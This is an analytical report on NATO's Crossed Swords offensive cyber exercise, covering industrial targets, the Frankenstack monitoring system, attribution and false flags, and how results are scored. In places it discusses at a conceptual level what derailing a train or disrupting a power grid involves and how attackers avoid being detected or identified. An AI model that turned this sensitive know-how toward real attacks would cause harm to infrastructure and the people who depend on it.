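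Trainees at Crossed Swords have three days for the whole operation, including sending the deceptive emails and moving through the office network. Blumbergs writes in the thesis that when trainees attack the industrial devices, an instructor asks leading questions to help them reach the answer in a reasonable time.

The exercise also goes beyond the research because other groups in the red team have to get into the control network before the industrial attacks can begin. The 2019 paper assumes that the red team already has this access. It lists about ten ways to get it, such as an engineer's infected laptop or a breach of the office network, but its detailed account starts after that point.

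In an earlier project, published in 2017, Blumbergs and Vaarandi built Bbuzz, a tool for analysing undocumented protocols. It examines samples of a device's messages and then generates altered versions to reveal what each part of a message does. They meant it to reduce the expert labour needed at the start. Blumbergs used it on Link-1, a NATO protocol for sharing radar data, and made false aircraft appear on a radar screen. The result shows that obscurity gives a protocol limited protection. It also resembles the task on the exercise's maritime target, where the team puts false ships on a display.

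### The railway

The railway target uses the same family of Siemens controller as the bunker door but a different protocol. The team may stop the train or derail it, though derailing a train on a real line would be far harder.

To stop a train, the team has to find the controllers, learn what their outputs govern and cause any state in which the train can't proceed. This is fairly easy on real railways because signalling engineers design their equipment to halt traffic when something goes wrong, so a clumsy attack that only breaks the control system may well stop the trains.

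To derail the train, attackers need to understand the track as well as the controller. They need to know where the train is, how fast it is moving and which way the switches ahead of it are currently set, and they have to act at the right moment. They would also have to overcome the interlocking, the part of a signalling system that blocks dangerous combinations of signals and switches. Blumbergs and colleagues don't mention an interlocking or the layout of the line, and they don't say whether the train is a physical model or a simulation. If the range has no interlocking, a team that controls the stations faces no further barrier to a derailment, and the exercise makes the more destructive option look much easier than it is.

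### What is real and what is missing

The devices are the most realistic part of the range. Trainees work with commercial controllers, radios and vehicles, which have faults and quirks that a software imitation would probably lack. The protocols are also real, and Reintam told CyberScoop that the organisers chose the main ones in each industry so that trainees could apply what they learned to any telephone or energy company. This evidence is from 2018 and 2019, however. Dall and Hladky's slides on the 2025 edition list its participants and aims but no industrial equipment, so the realism of recent ranges is hard to judge.

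The networks are models that run real operating systems and software, and in 2018 the organisers also reproduced how a military base depends on civilian companies. But a network built for an exercise is newer and tidier than one that a power company has extended for thirty years, and it has few real users. Companies also have good reason not to share their actual designs, which John Yarger, who builds military simulations at Carnegie Mellon University, described to CyberScoop as "a blueprint for attacking their infrastructure".

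The range includes more of the physical process for some targets than for others. The ground vehicles are real machines, and the base stations connect to a live mobile network. For the power grid, the organisers describe the terminal that switches the supply but no generators, lines or consumers. In a real grid, opening one breaker changes the flow of power elsewhere, and the disturbance may fade within seconds or spread across a region. A commander who wants to cut power to one base and nothing else has to predict whether it will spread. If the range has only a switch and a load that loses power, the exercise can't test that prediction.

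Locked Shields has gone further. For its 2026 edition, the SANS Institute, a security training company, connected a power generation system to the transmission system that the CCDCOE had already built. An attack on transmission affected every defending team, and when one team's generator failed, the shortage spread to its neighbours. The installation had 69 physical control devices, and Computer Weekly reported that the decisions of the 16 teams would have an immediate physical effect on the grid. For the 2018 edition, Siemens and other suppliers spent months preparing a grid control system and other equipment, according to the U.S. Army's *2d TSB cybersecurity division at the forefront* (2018). The organisers of Crossed Swords could presumably borrow from this work, though no public account confirms that they have. The same facility in Tallinn has also hosted simulated power grids and railway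 control for another exercise, according to DVIDS's *Maryland Guard and Estonian partners defend critical infrastructure in dynamic cyber exercise*.

The descriptions barely mention safety systems. Power grids have protective relays that automatically disconnect a line when they detect a fault, and factories have separate controllers that shut a process down before it becomes dangerous. Attackers who want to cause lasting damage usually have to defeat these as well. The thesis mentions a safety function once, in an example about a data centre with a blast door. The red team could open the door by attacking its controller or by cutting the power, which would trigger the door's fail-safe procedure. Here the safety function helps the attackers, as it does when a real door unlocks during a power cut. Nothing in the published list requires the team to defeat a safety function that hinders its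 attack.

The range also lacks plant operators. The blue team plays the adversary's security staff. It looks for traces of the red team and may get permission to break into the red team's machines, often by exploiting carelessness such as an unchanged default password. This puts pressure on the red team to protect itself. But nobody plays the control room engineer who would notice that a breaker had opened, close it again and phone the substation to ask what happened, so an effect lasts as long as the red team wants it to.

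### What real attacks on power systems required

The attack on three Ukrainian electricity distributors in December 2015 shows how much this matters. After months inside the companies' networks, the intruders opened breakers through the operators' own control software and cut off about 225,000 customers. They had also prepared for the staff's response, flooding a call centre with calls and disabling equipment that the companies would have used to recover remotely. Engineers restored power within hours by driving to the substations and operating the switches by hand.

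A year later, intruders cut the power to part of Kyiv for about an hour with malware that could send commands in several industrial protocols, including IEC-104, the one used on the Crossed Swords range. Later analysis indicated that they had also tried to disable protective relays, which might have led to physical damage when the operators restored power, but that part of the attack failed.

Both attacks involved getting valid commands to the equipment that switches the power, and Crossed Swords prepares its trainees for that step. The outcome of each attack then depended on things that the published design of the range leaves out. Slides from the security conference TROOPERS (2019) divide an attack on a physical process into access, discovery, control, damage and clean-up, and add two further tasks, obtaining feedback and preventing a response. The exercise covers access thoroughly, and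 control at the level of individual devices. It covers the discovery of devices and protocols, but a team can probably succeed without learning much about the process behind them. The last stages hardly arise if the range has no working process to damage and no operators to respond.

Preparation time is the hardest element to reproduce. NATO official Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe said that preparations for the December 2025 attack on Polish energy and heating sites began about nine months beforehand (InternetUA, *НАТО провело в Естонії найбільші кібернавчання в історії Альянсу*, 2026, citing the Financial Times). He did not say how much of that time went to gaining access, studying the plants or waiting for a suitable moment, but the total is comparable to the months the intruders spent in the Ukrainian networks. At Crossed Swords, the organisers do much of this preparation for the team.

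## How are the attackers monitored, and how does attribution enter the exercise?

At Crossed Swords, the yellow team shows the attackers which of their actions have been noticed while the operation is still under way. Intruders in real networks rarely find this out. The team uses Frankenstack, a monitoring system that the CCDCOE and its partners have developed since 2016, largely from open-source software. *Automating Defences against Cyber Operations in Computer Networks* (Pihelgas, 2021) traces the system to a problem in the early editions of the exercise, which Pihelgas knew first-hand as a member of the yellow team.

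In those years the yellow team briefed the attackers at the end of each day. It had time for only the most notable observations, and an attacker who had set off an alarm in the morning had probably forgotten the details by then. Several analysts went through the data by hand and did not always follow up the same kinds of attack. The trainees could not easily work out what the briefings left out. In CCDCOE's *New Research on Red-Teaming Technical Capabilities and Cyber Defence Exercises*, the researcher Markus Kont explains that attackers are typically not experts in monitoring tools, so they don't know how visible they are to defenders. For the 2017 edition, the developers automated as much of the analysis as they could and spent a week during the test run building the new parts.

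### What the system records

| Source | What it records | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored network traffic | A copy of the messages that pass between machines | Encryption can hide their content |
| Flow records | Which machines communicated, when, and how much data they sent | No content at all |
| System and application logs | Log-ins, commands, programs that ran, requests to websites | Only what each machine's settings tell it to log |
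| Performance measurements | Load on processors, memory and network connections | Many harmless causes |
| Decoys | Any contact with a false machine or use of a planted password | Nothing about attackers who avoid them |

The mirrored traffic comes from the virtual switches that connect the machines, so it includes messages within the internal networks. A sensor at the outer edge would miss most of what intruders do after they gain a foothold. The developers soon dropped the flow records from the routers because the software analysing the mirrored traffic could produce much the same information.

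Decoys produce less data but clearer evidence. Employees have no reason to open a server that does no work, so anyone who does is probably an intruder. Blumbergs describes how defenders can leave "breadcrumbs" on real machines, such as saved passwords or remote connections, that lead an attacker to a decoy. A simple decoy only raises an alarm, while one that lets the intruder do more takes more work to maintain but reveals more about the intruder's methods and aims. Blumbergs also recommends decoys for the red team's own servers, in case the adversary tries to break into them. The exercise has used parts of this design.

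At Locked Shields, the defenders control their own networks and could switch off monitoring software or change its settings. The trainees at Crossed Swords are the attackers, so the yellow team can keep monitoring software on all the targets, but it has to avoid protecting them by accident. The usual tools for detailed auditing on Linux also tend to tighten security, which might have closed the holes the organisers had left open. The yellow team chose a simple logging program instead, although the program's developers don't consider it reliable enough for security auditing on working systems.

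### From a scan to an alert

Suppose a member of the network group probes hundreds of addresses in quick succession to find out which machines are on an office network. The switches copy the probes to Suricata, a program that compares traffic with rules describing known attacks and raises an alert whenever one matches. Some of the probed machines also log the attempted connections, so a single action produces many records in several formats.

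The correlation software converts records to a common format and groups those that describe the same activity. The attacker should hear about a scan immediately, so the software doesn't wait for it to end. It collects records for a short time, sends an alert, and merges any repeats into the same entry. The alert appears on a large screen facing the red team, in Alerta, a program that lists alerts by priority. Trainees can also open the list on their own computers and filter it for the attack they are working on. The attacker sees what kind of activity the system detected and which machines it involved, and can try a quieter method. If nothing related happens for 15 minutes, the software archives the entry.

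Merging repeated events makes the list usable. In 2017, the system reduced 28,660 events to 691 entries, about 2.4% of the total, though that is still a lot to read during an attack.

The feedback can also reveal too much. A log entry may include the name of a machine the attackers have only just found, and a name such as "sharepoint" gives away what the machine does. A display called EVE draws each attack as an arrow on a map of the whole network, which the trainees are supposed to discover for themselves. In 2017 only the yellow and white teams could see EVE during the exercise, and the white team also used the monitoring to control the pace of the scenario. Afterwards, the yellow team replayed the attacks to the trainees at high speed, fitting a day into about 15 minutes. The replay made it easy to see patterns that are hard to spot in a list, such as hacked machines that kept contacting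 the attackers at regular intervals through otherwise quiet nights.

### The 2017 evaluation

Kont, Pihelgas and colleagues evaluated the new system in *Frankenstack: Toward Real-time Red Team Feedback* (2017), which Pihelgas reprints in the thesis. They observed the trainees, interviewed them informally during breaks, and sent them an online questionnaire. Fourteen of the 27 trainees answered, and just over half of those 14 had never attended another cyber exercise.

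| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Was the feedback useful for learning? | 79% agreed, 21% neutral |
| Did it arrive at the right speed? | 77% yes, 15% too slow, 8% too fast |
| Were the alerts accurate and sufficient? | 57% agreed, 43% neutral |
| Were the tools easy to use? | 38% agreed, 38% disagreed, 24% neutral |
| Did the tools distract you? | 30% yes, 64% no, 6% neutral |
| Did you learn a lot about how others can detect your actions? | 45% agreed |
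| Were you more careful than usual? | 30% agreed |
| How did the tools affect communication in the team? | 50% positively, 21% negatively, the rest neutral |

Blumbergs and colleagues later summarised these results more favourably than the figures justify. They write that most trainees checked the large screens about every 45 minutes. That is a fair rough average, but the answers varied widely. In the original survey, 38% checked every 30 to 50 minutes and another 38% "every 60 minutes or less", which presumably means once an hour or less often. They also write that most trainees found Alerta the most useful tool, but it received only 46% of the answers, ahead of a tool for searching recorded traffic with 31%. Their claim that the larger part of the trainees learned more about detection and tried to be stealthier has the weakest support, since only 45% reported the first effect and 30% the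 second.

An alert that arrives within moments is of limited use to a trainee who doesn't check the display until 45 minutes later. The trainees partly compensated by opening the displays on their own computers when they tried a new attack, which is when feedback is most valuable. But several said they were too absorbed in their objectives to switch between their tools and the feedback. Some talked to each other less because the information was already on the screens, and not everyone could interpret it. Kont and colleagues therefore recommended training the attackers on the tools beforehand and giving each sub-team its own monitoring station with an operator.

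Some trainees also knowingly used noisier methods as the deadline approached. In Blumbergs's 2018 survey of former participants, one respondent similarly wrote that being detected "did not influence our actions that much" because completing the mission became more important. Another said the best part of the exercise was seeing an attack appear in the logs and then trying again with a lower profile. Of the 33 respondents, 30 rated the feedback as very or extremely valuable, but the ratings need some caution because the comments show that at least two respondents had served on the yellow team.

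The trainees had little reason to slow down. Pihelgas and Kont wrote in 2021 that the blue team mostly watched, so an attacker who set off an alert could often carry on. In a real operation, a single detection may end the team's access and warn the adversary about the team's other activity. The exercise is probably better at teaching attackers what defenders can see than at teaching them restraint. Neither survey measured whether trainees set off fewer alerts after receiving feedback. The recorded data might have helped to answer this, though the comparison would be difficult because the tasks changed from day to day.

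### The system after 2019

By 2019 the correlation rules had become hard to maintain. The sources used different formats for events, and a small change in one source could force the developers to rewrite many rules. They replaced the old software with Peek, a program they wrote that puts events into order and adds context before applying any rules. The new rules use Sigma, an open format for sharing descriptions of suspicious activity. The developers also built an automatic inventory of the range, so that the software can match a network alert, which may contain a machine's address, with a log that contains the machine's name.

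The rebuilt system labels events with entries from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers use. It also filters out events that occur in normal use, such as scheduled updates. According to Pihelgas, it received 673,225 events during the three days of the December 2020 edition, 85% of them from Windows machines. That was too many to turn into prompt feedback by hand.

*Utilizing MITRE ATT&CK to Create Adversary Reports of Live-Fire Cybersecurity Exercises* (Chmelař, 2020) used data from the first edition of 2020 to produce reports for discussion after the exercise. The reports listed the techniques that the system had detected, with ways to prevent and detect each one. Chmelař found them easy to follow when they covered a short period in one part of the network, but hard to understand when they covered the whole event. The plan was to check the method against what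 the red team did at Locked Shields 2020, but the organisers cancelled that exercise because of the pandemic. We therefore don't know how many of the attackers' techniques the reports missed or mislabelled.

Detailed public descriptions of Frankenstack end in 2021, when its developers treated commercial products as extra sources of data, separate from the system. Companies have continued to take part. Stamus Networks (2023), which sells network monitoring, joined the December 2023 edition. Splunk supplied tools and staff for the fourth year running, according to its *Crossed Swords 2025*. It provided "framework and data collection" and advised the attackers on how to leave fewer traces. This sounds like a larger role than supplying extra data, so commercial software may have replaced parts of Frankenstack. The advice also suggests that human analysts are again doing some of the work that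 the developers tried to automate in 2017.

### Finding out who attacked Berylia

"Attribution" refers to three tasks at Crossed Swords. The trainees have to work out who attacked Berylia, and they also try to keep the adversary from working out who is attacking it in return. The organisers need to know which trainees caused each event that the monitoring system records.

In Blumbergs's definition, responsive cyber defence is permissible only after a verified attack, so the team needs evidence before it counterattacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Crossed Swords 2017 Takes Cyber War Games to Next Level* (2017) lists gathering and analysing such evidence among the skills taught in the 2017 edition. Trainees can use logs and files from the damaged systems, the attack's source addresses, and devices that soldiers seize. A captured server or laptop can be especially valuable because it may hold the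 attackers' own files, whereas network traffic may lead only to a machine they hacked or rented.

Blumbergs cites a model by the political scientist Thomas Rid that divides attribution into tactical, operational and strategic levels. Roughly, these concern how the attack worked, what kind of operation it belonged to, and who was responsible and why. Investigators look at the language in the code, the attackers' servers and mistakes, the damage, and the political situation. They can often be confident about which machines and tools the attackers used, but they are usually less sure who was at the keyboard, and even less sure who gave the orders. Blumbergs also cites the European Union's guidance on joint diplomatic responses, under which officials collect and assess the information but attribution requires a political decision.

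At Crossed Swords, the organisers can compare the trainees' answer with the truth because they wrote the attack themselves. Real investigators can seldom do this. They may wait years for a confession, a leak or a trial, and may never get one. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained clues pointing to North Korea, which researchers later identified as forgeries. In 2020, American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack, but no court has tried them.

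A trail that organisers have planted is easier to follow than a real one, even if each piece of evidence looks authentic. The organisers need the trainees to finish the investigation in time to counterattack, so they have to leave enough evidence to reach an answer. The trainees know this and can keep looking until they find it. In a real case, the decisive log may never have existed, the attackers may have deleted it, or the owner of a foreign server may refuse to hand it over. Real networks also contain traces of unrelated intruders, who may use the same tools. Nobody seems to have measured how much easier the exercise is as a result.

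The fictional world makes attribution even easier, because Crimsonia is the only hostile country on the islands. A trainee who ignored the evidence would usually still name the right culprit. The exercise is a better test of attribution if trainees also have to identify the servers the attack passed through and explain how each piece of evidence supports their conclusion. The organisers could also vary the culprit from year to year. They have not published how often trainees get the attribution right or how they judge the trainees' reasoning.

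### Avoiding identification

Once the counterattack begins, the red team has to worry about the traces it leaves. Defenders can learn about the team from the addresses and tools it uses, its working hours and its habits. The team can try to stay anonymous, or it can imitate another group in a false-flag operation. The organisers leave open whether false-flag operations are legal.

Blumbergs proposes that the red team separate its servers by purpose, so that those in direct contact with the adversary don't lead straight back to the operators. The team should expect to lose the exposed servers and have replacements ready. If it poses as another group, in a false flag operation, it has to use that group's tools and methods even where its own are better, and any habit it forgets to change may give it away.

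Frankenstack can show the red team that a defender could detect an action, but the team still can't be sure that its disguise has worked. It may set off dozens of alerts without giving the adversary any idea who it is, or set off none for weeks and then reveal its nationality through one careless file. The team therefore learns stealth from alerts much more directly than it learns disguise.

A false flag is also hard to test on the range. The blue team already knows who the attackers are, so a forged clue can't really mislead it. Its members can judge whether the imitation is technically plausible, but not whether it would convince an investigator who didn't know the answer. A fair test would need a separate group of analysts who receive only the evidence and have several plausible suspects. Public descriptions of Crossed Swords don't include such a test.

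### Linking events to the attackers

The organisers are best placed to be certain who attacked, because they own the range and can question everybody on it. Even so, it took them some time to identify the attacking machine in a recorded event automatically. Suricata's alerts list a source and a target, but these show only the direction of the traffic that matched a rule. If a rule detects stolen data leaving a hacked server, the alert lists the server as the source, so the software would have labelled the victim as the attacker.

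Eric Leblond, a core developer of Suricata and a member of the yellow team, raised the problem with the people who write a widely used set of Suricata rules. They added a field that identifies which side is the victim. By September 2020, nearly 15,000 rules contained it, according to Pihelgas, so users outside the exercise also benefited. Peek combines this field with the inventory to identify the attacking and attacked machines and show whether the activity crossed the network's boundary or stayed inside.

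Tracing an attack to a machine may not show which sub-team was responsible. Suppose the client-side sub-team takes over an office computer and passes access to the network sub-team, which uses the computer to attack a controller. Both sub-teams' actions seem to come from the same machine. To separate them, the organisers need evidence from the attackers' side, such as the addresses assigned to each sub-team, records of the commands its members gave, or notes by the liaison who sat with them. With accurate clocks and complete records, they could assign most events to a sub-team with near certainty. The published descriptions of Frankenstack don't include such a record, and the 2017 evaluators were still hoping for a better exchange of information between the red and yellow teams.

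The feedback is limited because the software does not link actions to the sub-teams that took them. The evaluators recommended a monitoring station that shows each sub-team only its own mistakes, which would require that link. Trainees can often recognise their own actions from the time and the target, but this is harder when fifty people are attacking the same network. The missing link also makes it difficult to reconstruct afterwards which group's action enabled the next. Anybody using the same kind of monitoring to score several AI agents working together would need that information.

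## How is performance judged, and what do the results measure?

The organisers of Crossed Swords judge a team by whether it achieves its mission objectives. They have not published a points table. By 2019, the trainees had achieved every objective only once. Blumbergs and colleagues write that the other teams partly completed their missions, but don't say how many objectives each edition had or which ones the teams missed. No scoring scheme for a later edition appears to be public either. The later research is mostly about the command staff. For example, *Enhancing Operational Planning and Situational Awareness for Cyberspace Operations*, by Arik, Venables and colleagues, uses the exercise to study planning rather than the success of attacks.

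### Mission objectives and training objectives

A mission objective is something the team has to achieve in the fictional conflict, such as cutting off the power to an enemy base. A training objective is something the trainees have to learn, such as working as one team or attacking by stealth. A team can learn a great deal without completing its mission, or might complete it and learn very little if its members are already experts. The organisers track both kinds of progress through the liaisons who sit with the sub-teams and through the monitoring system. They have published no standard for stealth, so it is unclear how many alerts a team could set off and still meet that objective.

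*Improving and Measuring Learning Effectiveness at Cyber Defence Exercises* (Maennel, 2017) reports that the organisers did not routinely measure what anybody had learned at the time. Sub-team leaders and the yellow team gave informal feedback during the exercise, there was a short discussion at the end, and the organisers recorded the lessons in a report. Maennel also explains that the mission itself is hard to assess because an objective takes many steps, several sub-teams share the work, and the difficulty of each step depends on the skills of the person attempting it.

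The same study comes closest to a public measurement of the attackers' success. Before the 2017 edition began, one of its developers chose four machines that differed in how hard they were to reach and how hard they were to exploit. The trainees broke into the adversary's email server, which was easy in both respects, and its central firewall, which was hard to reach but easy to exploit. They did not break into either of the machines that were hard to exploit, although one of them was easy to reach. Maennel took this as a sign that the network might be too complex for the trainees. Four machines are too few to establish that, but the result suggests that exploiting machines was a bigger obstacle than reaching them.

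Even for this small check, the researchers had to compare the alerts with the red team's own notes. The firewall passed on other machines' traffic under its own address, so many alerts that seemed to concern the firewall were about something else.

### How Locked Shields scores its defenders

At Locked Shields, the organisers score and rank the defending teams. *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises* (Mäses, Maennel and Brilingaitė, 2022) describes five main scoring categories. Technical tasks usually carry 65–75% of the weight and non-technical tasks the rest.

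| Category | What counts | Who or what judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime of services | Whether the team's systems work and people can use them | Automatic checks, and organisers who play the users |
| Attacks | Successful attacks on websites, networks and users' computers, which cost the team points | Red team reports, with automatic records of some attacks |
| Forensics | Answers about traces of an intruder in files the organisers supply | Mostly automatic checks |
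| Reporting | Reports on the situation and on the attackers | Human graders |
| Legal and media | Legal analysis, public statements and interviews | Human graders |

Uptime and attacks carry equal weight. If attacks counted for more, a team could protect its score by switching its systems off. The formula for uptime also punished short interruptions severely, at least until 2020. Pihelgas (2019), in *Design and Implementation of an Availability Scoring System for Cyber Defence Exercises*, gives it as a coefficient that the organisers multiply by the weight of the service. It simplifies to

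points = W^U

where W is the weight of the service and U is the fraction of the time it was working. A service with a weight of 1,000 earned about 933 points if it worked 99% of the time, 501 points at 90%, and only 32 at 50%. The reasoning was that companies expect their systems to work at least 99.9% of the time.

In 2021 the organisers replaced this formula with an S-shaped curve. They assumed that users tolerate a brief interruption, then quickly lose patience, and eventually stop caring whether a useless service works 5% or 10% of the time. Mäses and colleagues say more research is needed to find out whether real users behave this way. The choice of curve can considerably change a team's score for the same performance. According to EMAD's *‘Locked Shields 25’ concludes as Spain-led ‘Blue Team 15’ is dissolved* (2025), the Spain-led team kept its systems more than 83% operational throughout.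 Under the old formula, a 1,000-point service with 83% uptime would have earned 309 points.

Some teams tried to raise their scores without keeping their systems usable. They set up dummy services that answered the automatic checks, or replaced a working website with static copies of its pages. If they had been able to identify the scoring server, they could have blocked all other traffic. The organisers therefore changed the server's network addresses every five to ten minutes, varied the time between checks, and made its requests look like they came from an ordinary web browser. They also wrote checks that imitate a customer, for example by logging in to a shop and putting goods in the basket. In 2018 the system made more than 34 million checks in 16 hours. The organisers still have people test the systems, partly to catch teams whose systems pass only the automatic checks.

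CCDCOE changed the Locked Shields scoring again in 2025 but has published almost nothing about the new rules. *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (CCDCOE, 2025) mentions only "a redesigned scoring system rewarding collaboration and resilience". According to the Council on Foreign Relations, teams in early editions could earn extra points for cooperating with each other, but cooperation proved difficult to measure. Without seeing the new rules, outsiders can't judge whether the organisers have solved that problem.

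Not everyone thinks exercises should be scored. *The Concept of Cyber Defence Exercises (CDX)* (2019) calls scoring one of the most troubling issues in these exercises, because defenders nearly always object to the organisers' judgements, and cites the European Union's Cyber Europe as an exercise without scoring. At Locked Shields 2016, 15 of the 17 teams that answered a question from Maennel said they saw the event as a chance to learn, and two saw it as a competition. But when the organisers tried not to share the general ranking in 2021, most teams posted their totals in the common chat, so anyone could work out the ranking. For 2026, SecurityWeek listed the three highest-scoring teams in no particular order.

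A ranking has been less useful in Crossed Swords. The 2019 design had only one red team, so there was no other team to rank it against. A points table might also have discouraged trainees from trying unfamiliar methods, and trying them is one of the main reasons to attend.

### Why a defender's score does not measure the attacker

In most Locked Shields scoring categories, the points a defending team loses don't measure how well the attackers did. A badly written press statement, for example, loses a team points but doesn't help an intruder. Even lost uptime is usually the defenders' own doing, according to Mäses and colleagues, because the attackers mostly leave disruption until the final stages. Before then, services tend to fail because a team has protected them too aggressively.

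The score for attacks is more relevant, but it depends on the defenders as well as the attackers. In 2017 the red team tried to take control of an airport fuelling station and spill its fuel. The attackers had prepared several methods and attacked the same installation in all 19 defending teams' networks. They spilled all the fuel in four cases, some of it in two, and none in the other 13. The same attackers would seem much better if judged only on the four complete successes than if judged only on the 13 failures.

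The attackers at Locked Shields also hold back, because they have to treat the teams equally. An attacker who finds an unusually good way into one network can't exploit it fully. *Timely Feedback in Unstructured Cybersecurity Exercises* (2017) describes a smaller exercise, modelled on Locked Shields, in which the attackers followed a fixed scenario to put the same load on every team. At Locked Shields, the organisers who play the users open files when the attackers ask them to, and the scenario assumes that the users have been deceived. This makes the contest fairer for the defenders, but it spares the attackers the difficult job of deceiving users themselves.

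The total score leaves out even more. Mäses and colleagues compare three teams with similar totals, one of which was much better at stopping attacks but worse at keeping its services running. That team would have been the hardest of the three for an attacker to defeat, but the final ranking would not show this.

Evaluators can score attackers directly. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) lists measures that other researchers have proposed, including the number of successful attacks, how often the attackers gained access to a target, and the share of its open services they identified. These are easy to count, but alone they would suit Crossed Swords poorly. A team that broke into twenty office computers without getting near the railway could score higher than a team that stopped the train by breaking into only three machines.

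### How the organisers' help affects the result

A Crossed Swords result reflects the organisers' decisions as well as the trainees' ability. Hints from the liaisons almost certainly raise it above what the team would achieve alone. The increase may be large, because later steps in a mission depend on earlier ones. Suppose a mission has five steps, and an unaided team has a 60% chance of completing each one. Its chance of completing all five is 0.6^5, or about 8%. If hints raise the chance at each step to 90%, the chance of completing all five rises to 59%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the chances as independent, but it shows how modest help at each step can greatly improve the final result. The organisers haven't published how many hints they gave or which objectives the teams reached without any.

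A hint can also hold a team back if a liaison steers it away from an unplanned route that would have worked. This effect is probably smaller, because the organisers accept unplanned routes that serve the mission.

Footholds can bias the result in either direction. A strict judge on the blue team may refuse a deceptive email that would have fooled an ordinary employee, and a lenient judge may accept a poor attempt. The second error seems more likely when time is short. The blue team may also slow down a strong team and help a weak one, and comparing their results would then underestimate the difference in their abilities.

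Live feedback from the monitoring system mainly raises a team's result for stealth. One trainee told Maennel in 2017 that "every time I got spotted, I changed my IP", meaning the network address the attack came from. Another trainee learned details of the network's layout from the screens and would not otherwise have known them, so the feedback also helped with reconnaissance. Because the screens distracted some trainees, the feedback could help or hurt the mission overall, but it will probably make the team look stealthier than it would in a real network.

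The organisers change the scenario every year, and much of the team changes with it. This makes comparisons between years unreliable, though it doesn't bias a single result in a predictable direction. The 2017 edition, for example, was the first with a combined cyber and physical engagement, according to Defense Daily's *European Cyber Center Conducts Exercise With First Cyber-Kinetic Engagement* (2017). If a later team achieves less, its members may be weaker or its targets harder. The organisers may also make the exercise harder as trainees improve, in which case the results could stay flat for years while the attackers became much better. Each team probably also achieves less because it is new.

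Training also affects who does which job. Maennel points out that the organisers have to choose between giving participants tasks they already know how to do and tasks they will learn from. A commander in a real operation would give the hardest job to the best person available. If an instructor gives that job to somebody who has never done it, the team's chance of success falls. The three-day limit lowers the result further.

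The organisers can fairly reply that all this is deliberate. They want people to learn, and they explicitly reject the goal of completing the planned scenario no matter what. One trainee in 2017 complained of staring at servers that turned out not to be vulnerable, and only 64% of respondents said they had received enough help. Maennel recommended more intervention, with planned limits on how long somebody may work on a target before getting help, and regular breaks for the sub-teams to share what they had learned.

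This is a good defence of the exercise as training, but also a good reason not to use its results to measure what the team could do alone. A complete success shows that a guided team found a working route through the range in the time available, which is evidence that the tasks were possible. A failure is harder to interpret, because the team may have lacked an essential skill or chosen its priorities badly, or one sub-team may have been unlucky with a server.

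### One complete success in five editions

The record would be too short to say much about how often teams succeed even if every edition had been equally hard and no one had received help. Blumbergs and colleagues mention one complete success in "past iterations" but don't say how many iterations there were. The 2019 edition was the fifth by the organisers' numbering, so five is a reasonable total, though four or six would also fit the evidence.

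One success in five is a rate of 20%. The true success rate, which is the proportion of missions that such teams would complete in the long run, could be very different. An exact 95% confidence interval gives the range of rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. Its lower end is the rate p at which a team would have only a 2.5% chance of one or more successes in five attempts:

1 − (1 − p)^5 = 0.025

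This gives a rate of about 0.5%. The upper end is the rate at which a team would have only a 2.5% chance of one success or none:

(1 − p)^5 + 5p(1 − p)^4 = 0.025

This gives about 72%. The record therefore fits both teams that almost never complete the mission and teams that complete it more than two-thirds of the time.

| Complete successes | Observed rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
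| 1 in 4 | 25% | 0.6% to 81% |
| 1 in 5 | 20% | 0.5% to 72% |
| 1 in 6 | 17% | 0.4% to 64% |
| 2 in 10 | 20% | 2.5% to 56% |
| 20 in 100 | 20% | 13% to 29% |

The uncertainty about the number of editions has little effect on the width of the interval. Repeating the exercise would narrow the interval much more, but it would take many repetitions. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, the interval is still more than 50 percentage points wide, and with 20 in 100 it is about 17 points wide. As a rough rule, halving the width takes four times as many attempts.

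Comparing two teams is also difficult with so few attempts. If two teams make five attempts each, and one succeeds once and the other four times, the second may not be better. Two equally good teams with five successes between them would split them at least this unevenly about 21% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Crossed Swords meets neither condition well, because the scenario changes and some people and lessons carry over from year to year. Running one scenario a hundred times with the same team wouldn't fix this, since the members would remember the answers after the first run. The organisers would need a hundred comparable teams of fifty people, which no alliance could spare.

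The organisers of Crossed Swords could learn more from each edition by publishing which objectives each team achieved. A record of only complete successes does not distinguish a team that achieves nine objectives out of ten from one that achieves none. Ten objectives in one mission are still not ten independent attempts, because a team that never gets its first foothold may fail at all of them.

### Do the trainees improve?

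The mission results are weak evidence of ability, but this would matter less if the organisers could show that people leave the exercise more skilled than they arrived. Maennel also used the 2017 survey on the monitoring system to ask about skills. In 87% of the answers, trainees reported some improvement, and 93% of respondents were satisfied with the exercise. This is encouraging, but Maennel did not test trainees' skills before and after the exercise. Only about half of them answered the survey, and people who have just spent three intense days on an exercise may overestimate what they gained.

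The evidence from Locked Shields is a little broader but no more conclusive. Only four of nineteen teams answered a survey after the 2016 exercise, and all four agreed that they had learned something useful for their jobs. In 2017, 69% of returning participants recalled a skill they had learned at an earlier Locked Shields. Mäses and colleagues did not use tests before and after the exercise because they had limited access to the teams and could not feasibly repeat such complex tasks. In *Evaluating Blue Team TTPs Against Cyber Threats*, Tammsoo (2026) set out to study all 18 defending teams from 2024 but obtained data from only four, and reports that a 2025 CCDCOE survey also had a very low response rate.

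Maennel tried a more objective approach at Locked Shields, recording when an attack begins, when it succeeds, and when the defenders detect, respond to and resolve it. If a team's times improve over several attacks, it has probably learned something. The trial with the airport fuelling station showed why it is risky to rely on participants for these times. The scoring system recorded one team stopping the first spill at 07:44, but the team reported noticing suspicious activity only at 09:00. Maennel recommended taking the times from recorded network traffic instead, though a technical fault had prevented the organisers from recording the traffic needed to test this.

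Some evidence comes from outside the two exercises. Blumbergs and colleagues cite an American study from 2004 in which participants' knowledge increased after they trained on a simulator for computer network operations. The simulator offered only simple attacks, and people who know more about an operation may still be unable to carry one out. Tammsoo cites an analysis of regional student competitions in the United States in 2020, in which experienced teams and those with earlier simulation training scored significantly higher. The training may have helped, but stronger or keener teams may also have sought out more of it.

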